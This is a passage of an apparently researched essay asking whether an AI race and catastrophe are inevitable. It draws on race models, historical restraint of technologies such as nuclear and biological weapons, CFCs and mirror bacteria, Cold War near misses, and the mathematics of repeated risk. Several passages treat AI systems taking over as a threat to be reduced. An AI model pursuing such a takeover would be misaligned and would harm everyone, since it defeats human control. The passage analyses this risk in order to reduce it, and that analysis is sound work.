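If labs still competed for the prize but each counted the full danger from its own research, as perfect liability would make it do, the chance of catastrophe would be 33 percent. One lab that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow down less than it does. Requiring every lab to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 percent lowers the risk only to 54 percent, because the labs respond by racing faster.

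Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a published scenario, then set the strength of competition so that the labs would race at that speed. These figures therefore aren't estimates of real risks. The model can show what would follow if competition were this strong, but not whether it is.

Gan also finds that labs would slow to the coordinated pace if every lab published its findings immediately, since none could get ahead. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and what they publish also reaches foreign rivals, which the model doesn't account for.

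A government can impose a common rule on companies in its own country. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that a race to the bottom is much harder to control across national borders. The economist Kaushik Basu likewise argues that coordination within the industry may not be enough, because China could surge ahead if the United States held back. Since no higher authority can impose a rule on states, they need an agreement that each has its own reasons to keep.

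### Disagreement about the risk

Two companies can face the same danger but have different incentives because they judge the risk differently. Suppose one thinks *p* is 0.3 and the other thinks it is 0.1. The more worried company would pace if it could trust its rival to do the same. But the rival expects 7 from racing alone and only 4 if both pace, so it will break an unenforced agreement. Foreseeing this, the worried company races too, because it expects −2.5 if both race and −6 if it paces alone. Both companies would still prefer pacing together to racing together, so inspections and penalties could make the agreement hold.

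If the less worried company thinks *p* is only 0.02, enforcement isn't enough. It expects 4.5 from mutual racing and only 4 from mutual pacing, so it doesn't want the agreement. New evidence might change its mind. The worried company could also pay it to pace, since mutual pacing is worth 6.5 more than mutual racing to the worried company and only 0.5 less to the other. *The IAEA Solution* describes a similar bargain between countries, in which the one that is behind gives up a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

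In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model how perceived danger affects two states' choice between pausing work on superintelligence and racing with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. A catastrophe can do the states more harm than victory would do them good. Both race if they think the harm would be small, and both pause out of self-interest if they think it would be large enough. In between, the result can be a stag hunt, in which each state prefers to pause if the other pauses but to race if the other races. Another possible result, if one state is well ahead, is that the leader pauses while the laggard races because it sees a small chance to overtake.

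Roussel and colleagues argue from surveys and public statements that people increasingly see the danger as serious, but they concede that room for a moratorium currently looks limited. Their preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of them are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. Opinion polls are also weak evidence about what the leaders of rival states believe.

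*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that supporters of racing overestimate what the winner gains and overlook that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If so, a state may be in a prisoner's dilemma only because it has misjudged the value of winning.

Doubts about a rival's judgement can be as harmful as disagreement about the danger. In *Racing to Ruin*, each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, the firms may either stop at once or race until disaster. When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

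### What a model can prove

A race can follow logically from a model's assumptions. In the two-company game at *p* = 0.1, two rational companies that choose once, can't make binding agreements and care only about the stated payoffs will both race. Catastrophe still isn't certain, since they avoid it nine times out of ten.

*Racing to Ruin* comes closer to proving inevitability, because disaster has a probability of 1 in the equilibria where neither firm ever stops. Even there, the disaster is certain because of what the firms choose, so it isn't inevitable for them. Either firm could stop, and its rival would stop too once it noticed, although disaster might strike first. Each firm keeps going because it would lose too much ground while it waited for its rival to notice.

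Governments can change many of the conditions that produce a race in these models, including the size of the prize, the penalties for racing and how quickly rivals learn of each other's progress. They can also fund safety research and encourage companies to merge their projects. Armstrong and colleagues think no one can do much to change how far skill outweighs risk-taking, since this depends largely on the technology, but they suggest directing research towards approaches in which cutting corners brings little advantage.

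Whether slowing down makes AI safer is an empirical question that an agreement between labs can't settle. In Gan's model, slowing down helps because safety research continues in the meantime and makes each later system less dangerous. If researchers learned nothing, a slower pace would only prolong people's exposure to dangerous systems, and even labs acting together would have no reason to slow down.

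## Historical cases: technologies stopped, delayed or redirected

Governments and scientists have sometimes held back technologies they could have built, and these cases show how rivals behave in practice rather than in the models. Barnett and colleagues claim that restraint succeeds only where a good substitute exists or the technology offers no quick advantage. The newsletter Obsolete has published the opposite claim, that no technology is inevitable, "not even something as tempting as AGI".

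The strongest form of restraint is foreclosure, which means keeping anyone from building a technology at all. People can also delay a technology or redirect its development to a safer form. Barnett and colleagues accept that delay and regulation may be possible, so their claim is about foreclosure. A clear counterexample would be a case in which every capable actor permanently gave up a feasible technology that offered a large, quick advantage and had no substitute.

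### Nuclear weapons

The United States built nuclear weapons in 1945, and the Soviet Union, Britain and France had followed by 1960. Most people then expected many more countries to do the same. *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings* (Gard, 2012) quotes President Kennedy at a March 1963 news conference, where he feared that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15, 20 or even 25 later in the 1970s. This did not happen, as Scientific American's *JFK, nuclear weapons and the 1963 Peace Speech* notes. More than sixty years later, nine states have nuclear weapons.

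The main legal tool was the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return, they got access to civil nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The United States also promised to defend allies such as West Germany and Japan, and it pressed South Korea and Taiwan to end their weapons programmes.

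*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), an essay by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, counts roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned. If each programme belonged to a different state, only about a quarter of those states have nuclear weapons today.

A determinist can answer that an American promise of protection gave many of the others much of the security a bomb would have provided. That is true of West Germany and Japan, but less true of Sweden, which belonged to no alliance. Sweden gave up its bomb research after about two decades, although its leaders may have counted on American help in a war. South Africa secretly built six bombs, then dismantled them around 1990, when the threats on its borders were receding and white-minority rule was ending.

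Nuclear states have also rejected particular weapons. Maas mentions radiological weapons, or "death dust", which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned. Maas also mentions a 10-gigaton bomb that the physicist Edward Teller proposed but nobody built. It would have been about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. These cases fit the determinists' claim well, since a state with ordinary hydrogen bombs has little need of either weapon.

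Restraint kept the number of nuclear-armed states low, but it began after the first states had built the weapons. It also left their arsenals in place, so a false alarm could still start a war.

### Biological weapons

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The Soviet Union was one of its sponsors.

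The Soviet Union broke the treaty from the start. In the early 1970s it set up a network of laboratories and factories, most under a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and outsiders could not prove otherwise for over a decade. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only when a senior scientist from it defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

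The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and attempts to add inspections collapsed in 2001. Fermenters used to make vaccines can also grow pathogens, so a weapons plant may look like a pharmaceutical factory.

This case counts against the idea that a substitute makes restraint easy. Both superpowers had nuclear weapons, which could do everything they might have wanted from biological weapons, and biological weapons are slow and can infect the attacker's own side. The United States judged that it could do without them. Even with a substitute, the Soviet Union cheated, apparently in part because its officials assumed that the Americans were cheating too. This is another stag hunt, in which an agreement both sides might prefer can fail because neither can see what the other is doing.

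The treaty still had some effect. Many states never started a programme, and Maas lists biological weapons among the programmes that were slowed or limited in what they achieved. But a superpower evaded the ban for about twenty years, which is a reason to doubt that signing a treaty is enough to control a technology.

### Recombinant DNA, cloning and edited babies

In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, DNA that combines material from different organisms. They worried, for instance, that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might escape and spread cancer. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied.

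The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with rules that matched precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as experiments continued without a disaster. Within a decade patients were injecting insulin made by engineered bacteria.

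The advantage here was large, since careers and soon whole companies depended on the method, and the postponed experiments had no real substitute. But the biologists gave up only a few months. They also worked in a small field where most people who could do the experiments knew one another, needed public grants, and could expect to lose their reputations if they published forbidden work.

Human cloning has stayed off limits for much longer. In 1997, Scottish scientists announced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, and dozens of countries then banned cloning people. UN News Centre's *General Assembly ban on all human cloning to be reconsidered* (2008) reports that the United Nations' 2005 declaration against all human cloning was non-binding and passed by only 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Countries disagreed mainly over whether to allow cloned embryos for medical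 research.

No one has confirmed the birth of a cloned person. Barnett and colleagues seem to be right that cloning offers no quick advantage, since a couple who want a child can nearly always use ordinary fertility treatment. But they probably put the date when human cloning became feasible too early. Scientists did not clone monkeys by the method used for Dolly the sheep until 2018, so technical difficulty may explain part of the apparent restraint.

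The norm against editing the genes that children inherit has already failed once. In 2015, a UNESCO bioethics committee said that people should not alter the genome in ways that pass to descendants (UN News, 2015). In 2018, the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced that he had used the gene-editing tool CRISPR on the embryos of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. Their father carried the virus, but doctors already had safer ways to prevent him from passing it on. Scientists around the world condemned He, and in 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

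His prosecution seems to have deterred others, so the norm partly recovered. This was possible because the harm was confined to a few children. If someone broke a norm against releasing an organism that spreads by itself, restoring the norm afterwards would be too late to contain the harm.

### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were the standard gases in refrigerators and spray cans when the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that the gases could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol. They first agreed only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, but within a few years they agreed to phase them out completely. They also restricted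 trade with countries that stayed outside the agreement and set up a fund to help poorer countries switch.

Good substitutes for CFCs in refrigeration weren't ready when governments started to negotiate a treaty, although people often cite CFCs as an easy case because industry had substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer, had cut back its search for them in the early 1980s, when regulation looked unlikely. In 1986 it said it could have them in about five years if the market made them worthwhile, and the treaty created that market. This strengthens Drago's point about solar power, that people can sometimes create the substitute that makes restraint easier. But the chemists had a narrow task, finding a gas that could cool a refrigerator, so the case doesn't show that people can create a substitute for any technology.

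Compliance with the treaty was also unusually easy to check, because anyone can measure CFCs in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, one of the banned gases, had been rising for several years. They traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell again. The Soviet Union could hardly have run a secret biological weapons programme in Siberia for two decades if inspectors had been able to detect it by sampling the air over Europe.

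### Mirror bacteria

The newest case is mirror bacteria, which don't exist yet. Many biological molecules are "chiral", meaning they could come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems, and the viruses and predators that keep bacteria in check, recognise their targets by shape, so they might fail to recognise a mirror bacterium. If one escaped, it could infect people, animals and plants on an unprecedented scale.

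In 2018, the scientists best placed to build mirror cells wanted to build them. DeMarco, in *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*, quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass, who recalled that none of the 80 or 90 specialists at a US National Science Foundation workshop that year thought mirror cells were a bad idea. The field expected a technical triumph, and the foundation gave one project three million dollars in 2019.

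The field reversed course in December 2024, when *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) appeared in *Science* with a technical report of about 300 pages. According to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, the paper's authors argued that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that the danger was not real. The 38 authors included Glass, recipients of the 2019 grant, and Richard Lenski, who started the twelve flasks of bacteria. Kate Adamala, the first author, had worked towards mirror cells. She told *Scientific American* (*Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*) that she could list the steps needed to build one, and that none depended on a breakthrough that might never come.

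Several American funders then said they would not pay for research aimed at mirror life, as The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports. Participants at a 2025 conference held in the spirit of Asilomar signed an appeal against it. The British research funder UKRI only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that could be misused. The US National Academies held a workshop on the benefits and risks and published its proceedings in 2026.

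Governments and international bodies became involved in 2026. In March the UN Scientific Advisory Board said that international guardrails should be in place well before mirror life becomes possible. *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a Straits Times article by organisers of a September meeting on the subject in Singapore, reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee called for a worldwide moratorium. On 20 July the United States Government (2026) banned federal funding for creating mirror organisms, which it now classes with research that makes pathogens more dangerous. A researcher who fails to recognise and report such work can lose federal funding for up to five years.

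The American rule has large gaps. It mostly doesn't cover purely computational work, and according to a footnote, stopping privately funded research will take further action by lawmakers. No binding global ban exists. Scientists also disagree about how early in the work toward a mirror bacterium the prohibition should begin, because drug makers want to use mirror molecules, which the body breaks down slowly, and the methods for making them are also steps toward such a bacterium.

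Mirror life is an impressive example of scientists giving up their own goal, but it's only weak evidence against the determinists. DeMarco reports an estimate that building a mirror microbe would take ten to thirty years and about half a billion dollars, so nobody who could build one has yet chosen not to. The benefits are also modest, since chemists can make mirror molecules without a mirror organism. Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, which summarises a report from the think tank RAND, warns that some people may go ahead because they dismiss the danger, think they can contain it, or want a weapon. The RAND report predicts few early warning signs and urges the United States to work with China now, since an agreement among allies alone could start the competition it was meant to prevent.

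### Controls that failed

Barnett and colleagues support their claim with three older attempts at control, all of which they count as failures.

After printing spread in the fifteenth century, Catholic monarchs tried to control it through licences and censorship, but Protestant books circulated anyway. In 1535 Francis I of France banned the printing of all books, but he gave up within weeks. Control was more successful in Spain and Italy, where censors and inquisitors kept Protestantism marginal. Most rulers wanted to stop their opponents from printing, not to abolish the press, which they wanted for their own decrees and prayer books.

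From the 1770s to 1843, Britain restricted the export of textile machinery. For much of that time it also forbade skilled workers to emigrate, because they knew the designs. Samuel Slater hid his trade and left for America in 1789, and was soon running a cotton mill in Rhode Island with machines built from memory. Smugglers took machines and drawings to continental Europe.

In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. It also promoted the Clipper Chip, a phone encryption device to which the government would have held a key. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. The government investigated him for three years but never charged him, although Barnett and colleagues write that it prosecuted developers. By 2000 the government had dropped the Clipper Chip and most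 of the export rules.

All three are poor analogies for a ban that everybody accepts. Britain used spinning machines and American agencies used encryption, and each wanted to keep for itself a technology that others could see working and badly wanted. The cases are much better evidence of what happens when one country tries to keep a lead in a technology that fits in a person's memory or on a disk. In that situation, the determinists are right that the secret usually gets out.

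### How collectors choose their cases

People who think AI can be restrained usually start with two collections of cases, but how the compilers chose the cases limits what the totals can prove.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, runs the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which looks for cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but didn't pursue it because it would harm others. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading related work, then pick a promising one to study. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases they have investigated. A longer list of "plausible" cases includes CFCs, the genetic engineering of humans and airships.

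The three cases investigated, all with enormous stakes, are geoengineering (cooling the planet, for instance by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere), nuclear power, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that geoengineering could bring benefits of one to ten trillion dollars a year for a thousandth of the cost, yet opposition from scientists and activists has prevented even small experiments. During the covid pandemic, infecting volunteers might have made vaccines available more than a month sooner, but the first such trial took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route.

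The advantage in the covid case was both huge and quick, which makes it look like the counterexample that determinists say doesn't exist, but AI Impacts doubts that it is one. Most of the benefit would have gone to the public, and a drug company that broke medical ethics to finish sooner might have earned little extra and lost its standing. The group says this uncertainty about who would have gained is its biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation.

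Maas searches more broadly, for any technology that people delayed, abandoned or never built, whatever the reason. He has put his longlist at about 160 candidates, many of which still need analysis. Some reflect fear of the consequences, but others reflect cost, bureaucratic infighting or oversight. He includes the electric car, for example, which he says lost to petrol around 1900 partly because drivers thought petrol engines more masculine. Weak batteries are at least as good an explanation, and if they were the cause, the electric car is not an example of restraint.

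Both collections start from technologies that people didn't pursue, so they can't show how often restraint succeeds. Estimating a success rate would require listing every technology that was feasible, tempting and feared at a given date, then counting how many were built. Nuclear weapons programmes come closest to such a list, so they are better evidence than most of the other cases.

Maas argues that the usual view of history has the opposite bias. People remember the weapons that appeared and the treaties that failed, but mostly forget the proposals that were quietly dropped. They may also assume afterwards that a dropped technology could never have worked. He concludes that restraint is more common than most people think, which seems right, though we can't tell from the list how much more common it is.

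### What the cases have in common

| Case | Military or economic advantage | Substitute | Would others notice a violation? | Capable actors | How long restraint held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of nuclear weapons | Very large | An ally's protection, for some states | Often, since plants and tests are large | Dozens of states | Since 1968, with a few exceptions |
| Biological weapons | Uncertain | Nuclear weapons, for great powers | Rarely | Dozens of states | Since 1975, but the Soviet Union cheated until about 1992 |
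| Recombinant DNA | Large | None for the postponed experiments | Usually, once someone published | A small field | Seven months, then rules |
| Human cloning | Small | Fertility treatment | Only if someone talked | Specialist laboratories | Since 1997, as far as anyone knows |
| Inherited gene editing | Small so far | Other ways to avoid most inherited diseases | Only if someone talked | Many laboratories | Until 2018, then partly restored |
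| CFCs | Moderate | Yes, partly because of the treaty | Yes, from air samples | A limited number of producers | Since 1987, with some illegal production |
| Mirror bacteria | Small, unless as a weapon | Chemical production of mirror molecules | Few early signs | None yet | Since 2024 |
| Printing | Large | None | Often, but too late | Thousands of printers | Failed in much of Europe |
| British textile machinery | Large | None | Sometimes | Any skilled emigrant | Leaked within years |
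| Encryption in the 1990s | Large | None | Rarely | Anyone with a computer | Under ten years |

No case in the table shows all capable actors giving up a large, quick advantage for decades without a substitute. The cases are therefore consistent with the determinists' rule as a claim about foreclosure. Ten famous examples can't prove a law, but there is no clear precedent for permanently banning a very useful technology.

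The rule is a poor general explanation of restraint. It doesn't predict that the Soviet Union would violate the ban on biological weapons while Sweden gave up its nuclear weapons program. Whether violations are visible and how many actors have to agree seem to matter about as much as the size of the advantage. A substitute can also come after the decision to restrict a technology, as it did with CFCs.

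### Where advanced AI fits

Advanced AI shares the feature of the nuclear case that is least favourable to restraint, a large advantage that comes quickly. Companies can also keep much of the profit. AI lacks several features that Maas found contributed to past decisions to hold back. Some abandoned technologies needed long, uncertain development with nothing to sell along the way, and some depended on a single institution that could cancel them. AI companies sell each model while they develop the next, and several companies are developing models at once.

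AI development is only partly visible to outsiders. Training a leading model takes large data centres full of specialised chips, which are about as hard to hide as a uranium enrichment plant. But AI Impacts notes that outsiders may not be able to tell a data centre that is training an AI from one that is updating a search engine, the same problem as with fermenters. A finished model is also just a file, so once its weights are public, controlling it would be like controlling PGP, and any restraint has to work before then.

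The small number of leading AI developers gives more reason for hope, as does the influence of scientists. In several of these cases, a few respected researchers changed what a whole field thought acceptable. But mirror biologists did this before anyone had built a career on a working mirror cell, whereas thousands of people already earn their living from advanced AI. AI Impacts doubts that a taboo on advanced AI would work this late.

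Regulators may matter more. AI Impacts notes that medical and nuclear regulators are blamed when something they approved goes wrong, but hardly at all when they refuse something useful. That bias has caused deaths and financial losses, but it has also kept large companies from doing things that would have been profitable. A government could give an AI regulator the same incentives if it could define what the regulator should refuse.

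Partial restraint also helps more with some technologies than with others. Two nuclear power stations are about twice as dangerous as one, so building half as many removes about half the risk. But a single powerful AI system might endanger everyone, in which case limiting the technology to nine countries, as with nuclear weapons, would be useless. In this respect AI is more like mirror bacteria than nuclear technology, although mirror bacteria, unlike AI, are not expected to be profitable.

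### Why decades of restraint don't prove it will last

No modern ban has been in place for long. If a ban had a 1 percent chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a 60 percent chance of lasting 50 years, but only a 13 percent chance of lasting 200. After 50 years without a collapse, we couldn't tell such a ban from a permanent one.

The conditions that make restraint possible also change. Taboos can break quickly, as the one on geoengineering research did. AI Impacts dates the first geoengineering proposal to 1974 and the end of the taboo to 2006, when the editor of a leading climate journal defied it. Within two years the number of papers on the subject had grown more than twentyfold. In Japan, according to Maas, the Tokugawa shoguns held back firearms for 250 years. Other historians think they restricted guns rather than banned them, but either way the policy ended soon after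 American warships arrived in 1853. Japan had been able to do without modern guns because no rival who had them was close enough to threaten it.

Technical progress also weakens restraint. The cost of making mirror bacteria, half a billion dollars, now protects the world from them, but it will fall as the methods improve. The Straits Times article cites a warning by Dario Amodei of Anthropic that a sufficiently powerful AI could considerably shorten the time needed to make one. The same trend affects AI development. A model that only the richest companies can train today may be within reach of many more developers in a few years, and each of them would also have to agree to any restraint.

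Restraint can slow a technology's progress, as it did with nuclear power. From around 1970, regulation and protest reduced the number of new reactors, engineers got less practice, and reactors stopped getting cheaper. Limiting the use of AI might slow its progress in a similar way, although developers can improve a model a great deal without releasing it.

A pause on AI might not have to be permanent. The biologists at Asilomar needed only enough time to work out which experiments were dangerous and how to contain them. If researchers can learn to build capable AI that doesn't try to take over, the pause must last until they have done so and developers everywhere use their methods. If they can't, it must last as long as anyone is able to build dangerous AI, which is much longer than any ban in the table has lasted.

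## Near misses and the arithmetic of repeated risk

Rival states have kept nuclear weapons ready to fire for more than seventy years without starting a nuclear war. Some people conclude that humanity can live with a very dangerous technology, and others that it has been lucky. The same disagreement will arise over AI if systems capable of a takeover exist for decades and none takes over. To settle it, we would need to know how close past crises came to disaster and whether the risk is falling.

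### The submarine B-59

On 1 October 1962, four Soviet diesel submarines left the Kola Bay for Cuba, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. The US Navy didn't know about the torpedoes. According to the National Security Archive (2012), a Washington research group that publishes declassified records, the captains had oral instructions to use them if an American attack holed the hull. On 24 October, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States told the Soviet and other governments that it would signal submarines to surface by dropping four or five harmless explosive charges. The Soviet commanders later said they never received the message.

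On 27 October, American ships dropped such charges on one of the submarines, B-59. The ships' deck logs document the pursuit and show that B-59 surfaced that evening. To reconstruct what happened on board, historians rely mostly on accounts Soviet officers gave more than thirty years later.

Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intercept team on B-59, gives a dramatic account in the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov*. The batteries were almost flat, the temperature was at least 45°C, and men were fainting in the bad air. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, couldn't reach Moscow. After about four hours he ordered an officer to ready the nuclear torpedo and shouted that the war might already have started. He then controlled his anger, consulted the deputy political officer and Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, and decided to surface.

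Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, placed the danger later, after Savitsky's submarine had surfaced. In a 2012 interview described by the National Security Archive (2022), he said Savitsky panicked when American planes flew low over the submarine with searchlights on and guns firing. Savitsky thought war had begun and called for an emergency dive and the nuclear torpedo. But a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway down from the conning tower. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling rather than attacking, called Savitsky back and calmed him down. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

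Arkhipov's only known public account, from 1997, confirms the planes, the searchlights and the captain's shock. He mentioned neither a torpedo order nor his own role, but he was angry that the story had come out, so his silence is only weak evidence against it. Ketov wasn't on B-59, and Orlov didn't witness the exchange on the conning tower. Two other B-59 officers later supported the claim that Savitsky called for the torpedo. He probably did, but it's unclear when.

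Neither Orlov nor Ketov describes a veto by Arkhipov, though in the popular version, which Nautilus repeats, he vetoed two senior officers who wanted to fire. Several other things might also have prevented a launch, including the blocked stairway, the torpedo officer, the time needed to prepare the weapon and Savitsky's own second thoughts. After a launch, President Kennedy would still have had to decide how to respond. But the accounts do suggest that a frightened captain, out of contact with his government, came close to using a nuclear weapon because he misread a signal.

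### Petrov's false alarm

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command at Serpukhov-15, a bunker south of Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. Soviet forces had shot down a passenger jet, Korean Air Lines Flight 007, 25 days earlier, as DePastino notes in an account for the Veterans Breakfast Club. The computer indicated that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false.

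He later explained that a real American attack would have involved far more than five missiles. Physics Today reports that he also distrusted the satellites, and that ground-based radar, which would have detected real missiles some minutes after the satellites did, showed nothing unusual.

Petrov made the right call under great pressure, but it is much less certain that he prevented a war. The computer sent such alarms up the chain of command automatically, and at least three higher command centres would have assessed this one. Soviet forces were also organised to retaliate after an attack had landed, so even if the General Staff had believed the alarm, it would probably have issued only a preliminary order and waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Still, relations with the United States were unusually bad, and no one knows how the leadership would have behaved if Petrov had confirmed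 the attack.

### How small risks add up

Suppose a catastrophe has the same probability *h* every year, provided it hasn't already happened. This probability is the hazard rate, and the chance of getting through *n* years without a catastrophe is (1 − *h*)ⁿ. If *h* is 1 percent, the chance of catastrophe within a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Within 500 years it is more than 99 percent, and it approaches certainty as the period gets longer.

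If the yearly risk is 1 percent for ten years, 0.5 percent for the next ten, and keeps halving each decade, the yearly risks add up to 10 × (0.01 + 0.005 + 0.0025 + ...) = 0.2. The chance of surviving forever is about e^(−0.2), or 82 percent, so the chance that the catastrophe ever happens is about 18 percent. If the risk instead declines a little every year at the same overall pace, the chance of catastrophe is about 14 percent.

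Even if the risk keeps falling, the chance of surviving indefinitely can be zero. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) gives the example of hazards with probabilities 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The chance of surviving the first three is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4. After *n* hazards it is 1/(*n* + 1), which shrinks towards zero. With probabilities of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, which fall faster, the chance of surviving them all is one half.

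If every yearly risk is below 1, the chance of lasting survival is positive if and only if the yearly risks add up to a finite sum. The chance of surviving a year with risk *h* is 1 − *h*, which is never greater than e^(−*h*), so the chance of surviving every year is at most e^(−*sum*), which is zero if the sum is infinite. If the sum is finite, the risks after some year add up to less than one half. The chance of a catastrophe after that year is then also less than one half, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their chances. The chance of surviving the earlier years is positive too, since there are only finitely many and none has a risk of 1, so the overall chance of survival is positive.

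| Yearly risk | Chance of catastrophe within 100 years | Chance that it ever happens |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 63% | 100% |
| Always 0.1% | 10% | 100% |
| 1% divided by the number of the year | 5% | 100% |
| 1%, halving every ten years | 18% | 18% |

"It will happen eventually" can therefore mean very little. In the table's third row, the risk is 1 percent in the first year, half of that in the second, a third of it in the third, and so on. Catastrophe is certain in the long run, but the cumulative chance would take around 10³⁰ years to reach 50 percent.

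### Whether the yearly risk can fall

Repeated risk makes an AI takeover inevitable only if the yearly risks have an infinite sum. It isn't enough to argue that there will be some risk every year once capable AI systems exist, because people may be able to keep the sum finite by making AI safer. Even if the risk is constant on the present course, a takeover isn't inevitable for anyone who could still change that course.

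Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, describes two ways to make a risk fall over time, which he calls being many and being smart. An example of being many is storing data on a growing number of hard drives. If each drive has a 50 percent chance of failing each year, and the owner adds one drive a year and replaces the broken ones, the data has about a 29 percent chance of lasting forever. This works only if the drives fail independently. If there is any constant yearly chance of destroying all of them at once, the data will eventually be lost. An AI takeover would be like losing every drive at once, so having many countries or companies wouldn't protect humanity in this way. People would have to be smart, which for Eubanks means getting steadily better at predicting and avoiding the danger.

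Whether slowing AI down would help depends on where the risk comes from. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, distinguish state risk, which comes from living with a given level of technology, from transition risk, which comes from developing something new. If all the risk is state risk and depends only on the level of technology, stopping progress forever keeps the hazard rate where it is and makes catastrophe certain in the long run. In that case, moving faster would reduce the danger, because people would spend less time at each risky level. At 1 percent a year, the risk is 4.9 percent over five years and 9.6 percent over ten.

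With transition risk, by contrast, each new AI system might carry a fixed chance of a takeover when someone first runs it. Delaying that first run would not change the risk, but never running the system would remove it. *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, an analysis of how survival odds change over time, adds that delay does matter if the size of the risk changes in the meantime.

That condition matters for AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve with time, whatever happens to the rest of technology. Speeding up the dangerous technology can then turn a finite total risk into an infinite one and reduce the chance of lasting survival to zero. In a later version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises total risk is typically positive and may be high. Their results are a good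 argument against freezing all technology forever, but a much weaker one against slowing AI while researchers work on its safety.

### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, which is a reason to expect that the risk in such systems will never fall to zero. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that designers didn't foresee and operators can't follow. In a tightly coupled system, each step quickly triggers the next and leaves little time to intervene. Perrow wrote the book partly in response to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, where a relief valve stuck open, the instruments gave confusing readings, and the operators acted on a wrong picture of the reactor.

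Perrow argues that better management can't fully solve the problem because the remedies conflict. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) explains that decentralising an organisation loosens the coupling but adds complexity, while centralising it does the reverse.

Perrow distinguished normal accidents from disasters caused by serious failures of management, which the technology hadn't made inevitable, as *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes. He also thought society could redesign or abandon the systems that produce normal accidents, rather than accept them. So even if a plant's operators can't avoid an accident, a government may be able to prevent it by closing the plant.

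Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others responded by studying organisations that run dangerous technology with very few accidents. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018) lists nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and the electricity grid among their cases. These "high-reliability organisations" look constantly for small failures, resist simple explanations, and let the people with the most relevant knowledge make decisions in an emergency. They also practise improvising so they can recover from failures nobody predicted.

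This research shows that complex, dangerous systems can run safely for long periods. But the researchers chose organisations that already had good records, so we can't tell from their work how many others did the same things and failed. Aircraft carriers also get thousands of landings to learn from, and a crew can survive a bad one.

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He thought this would be a hard test for Perrow's theory, because there had never been an accidental nuclear war. If the high-reliability researchers were right, the records should show backup systems catching errors and the military learning from its mistakes. Perrow's theory implied a hidden history of dangerous incidents, some caused by the safety measures themselves.

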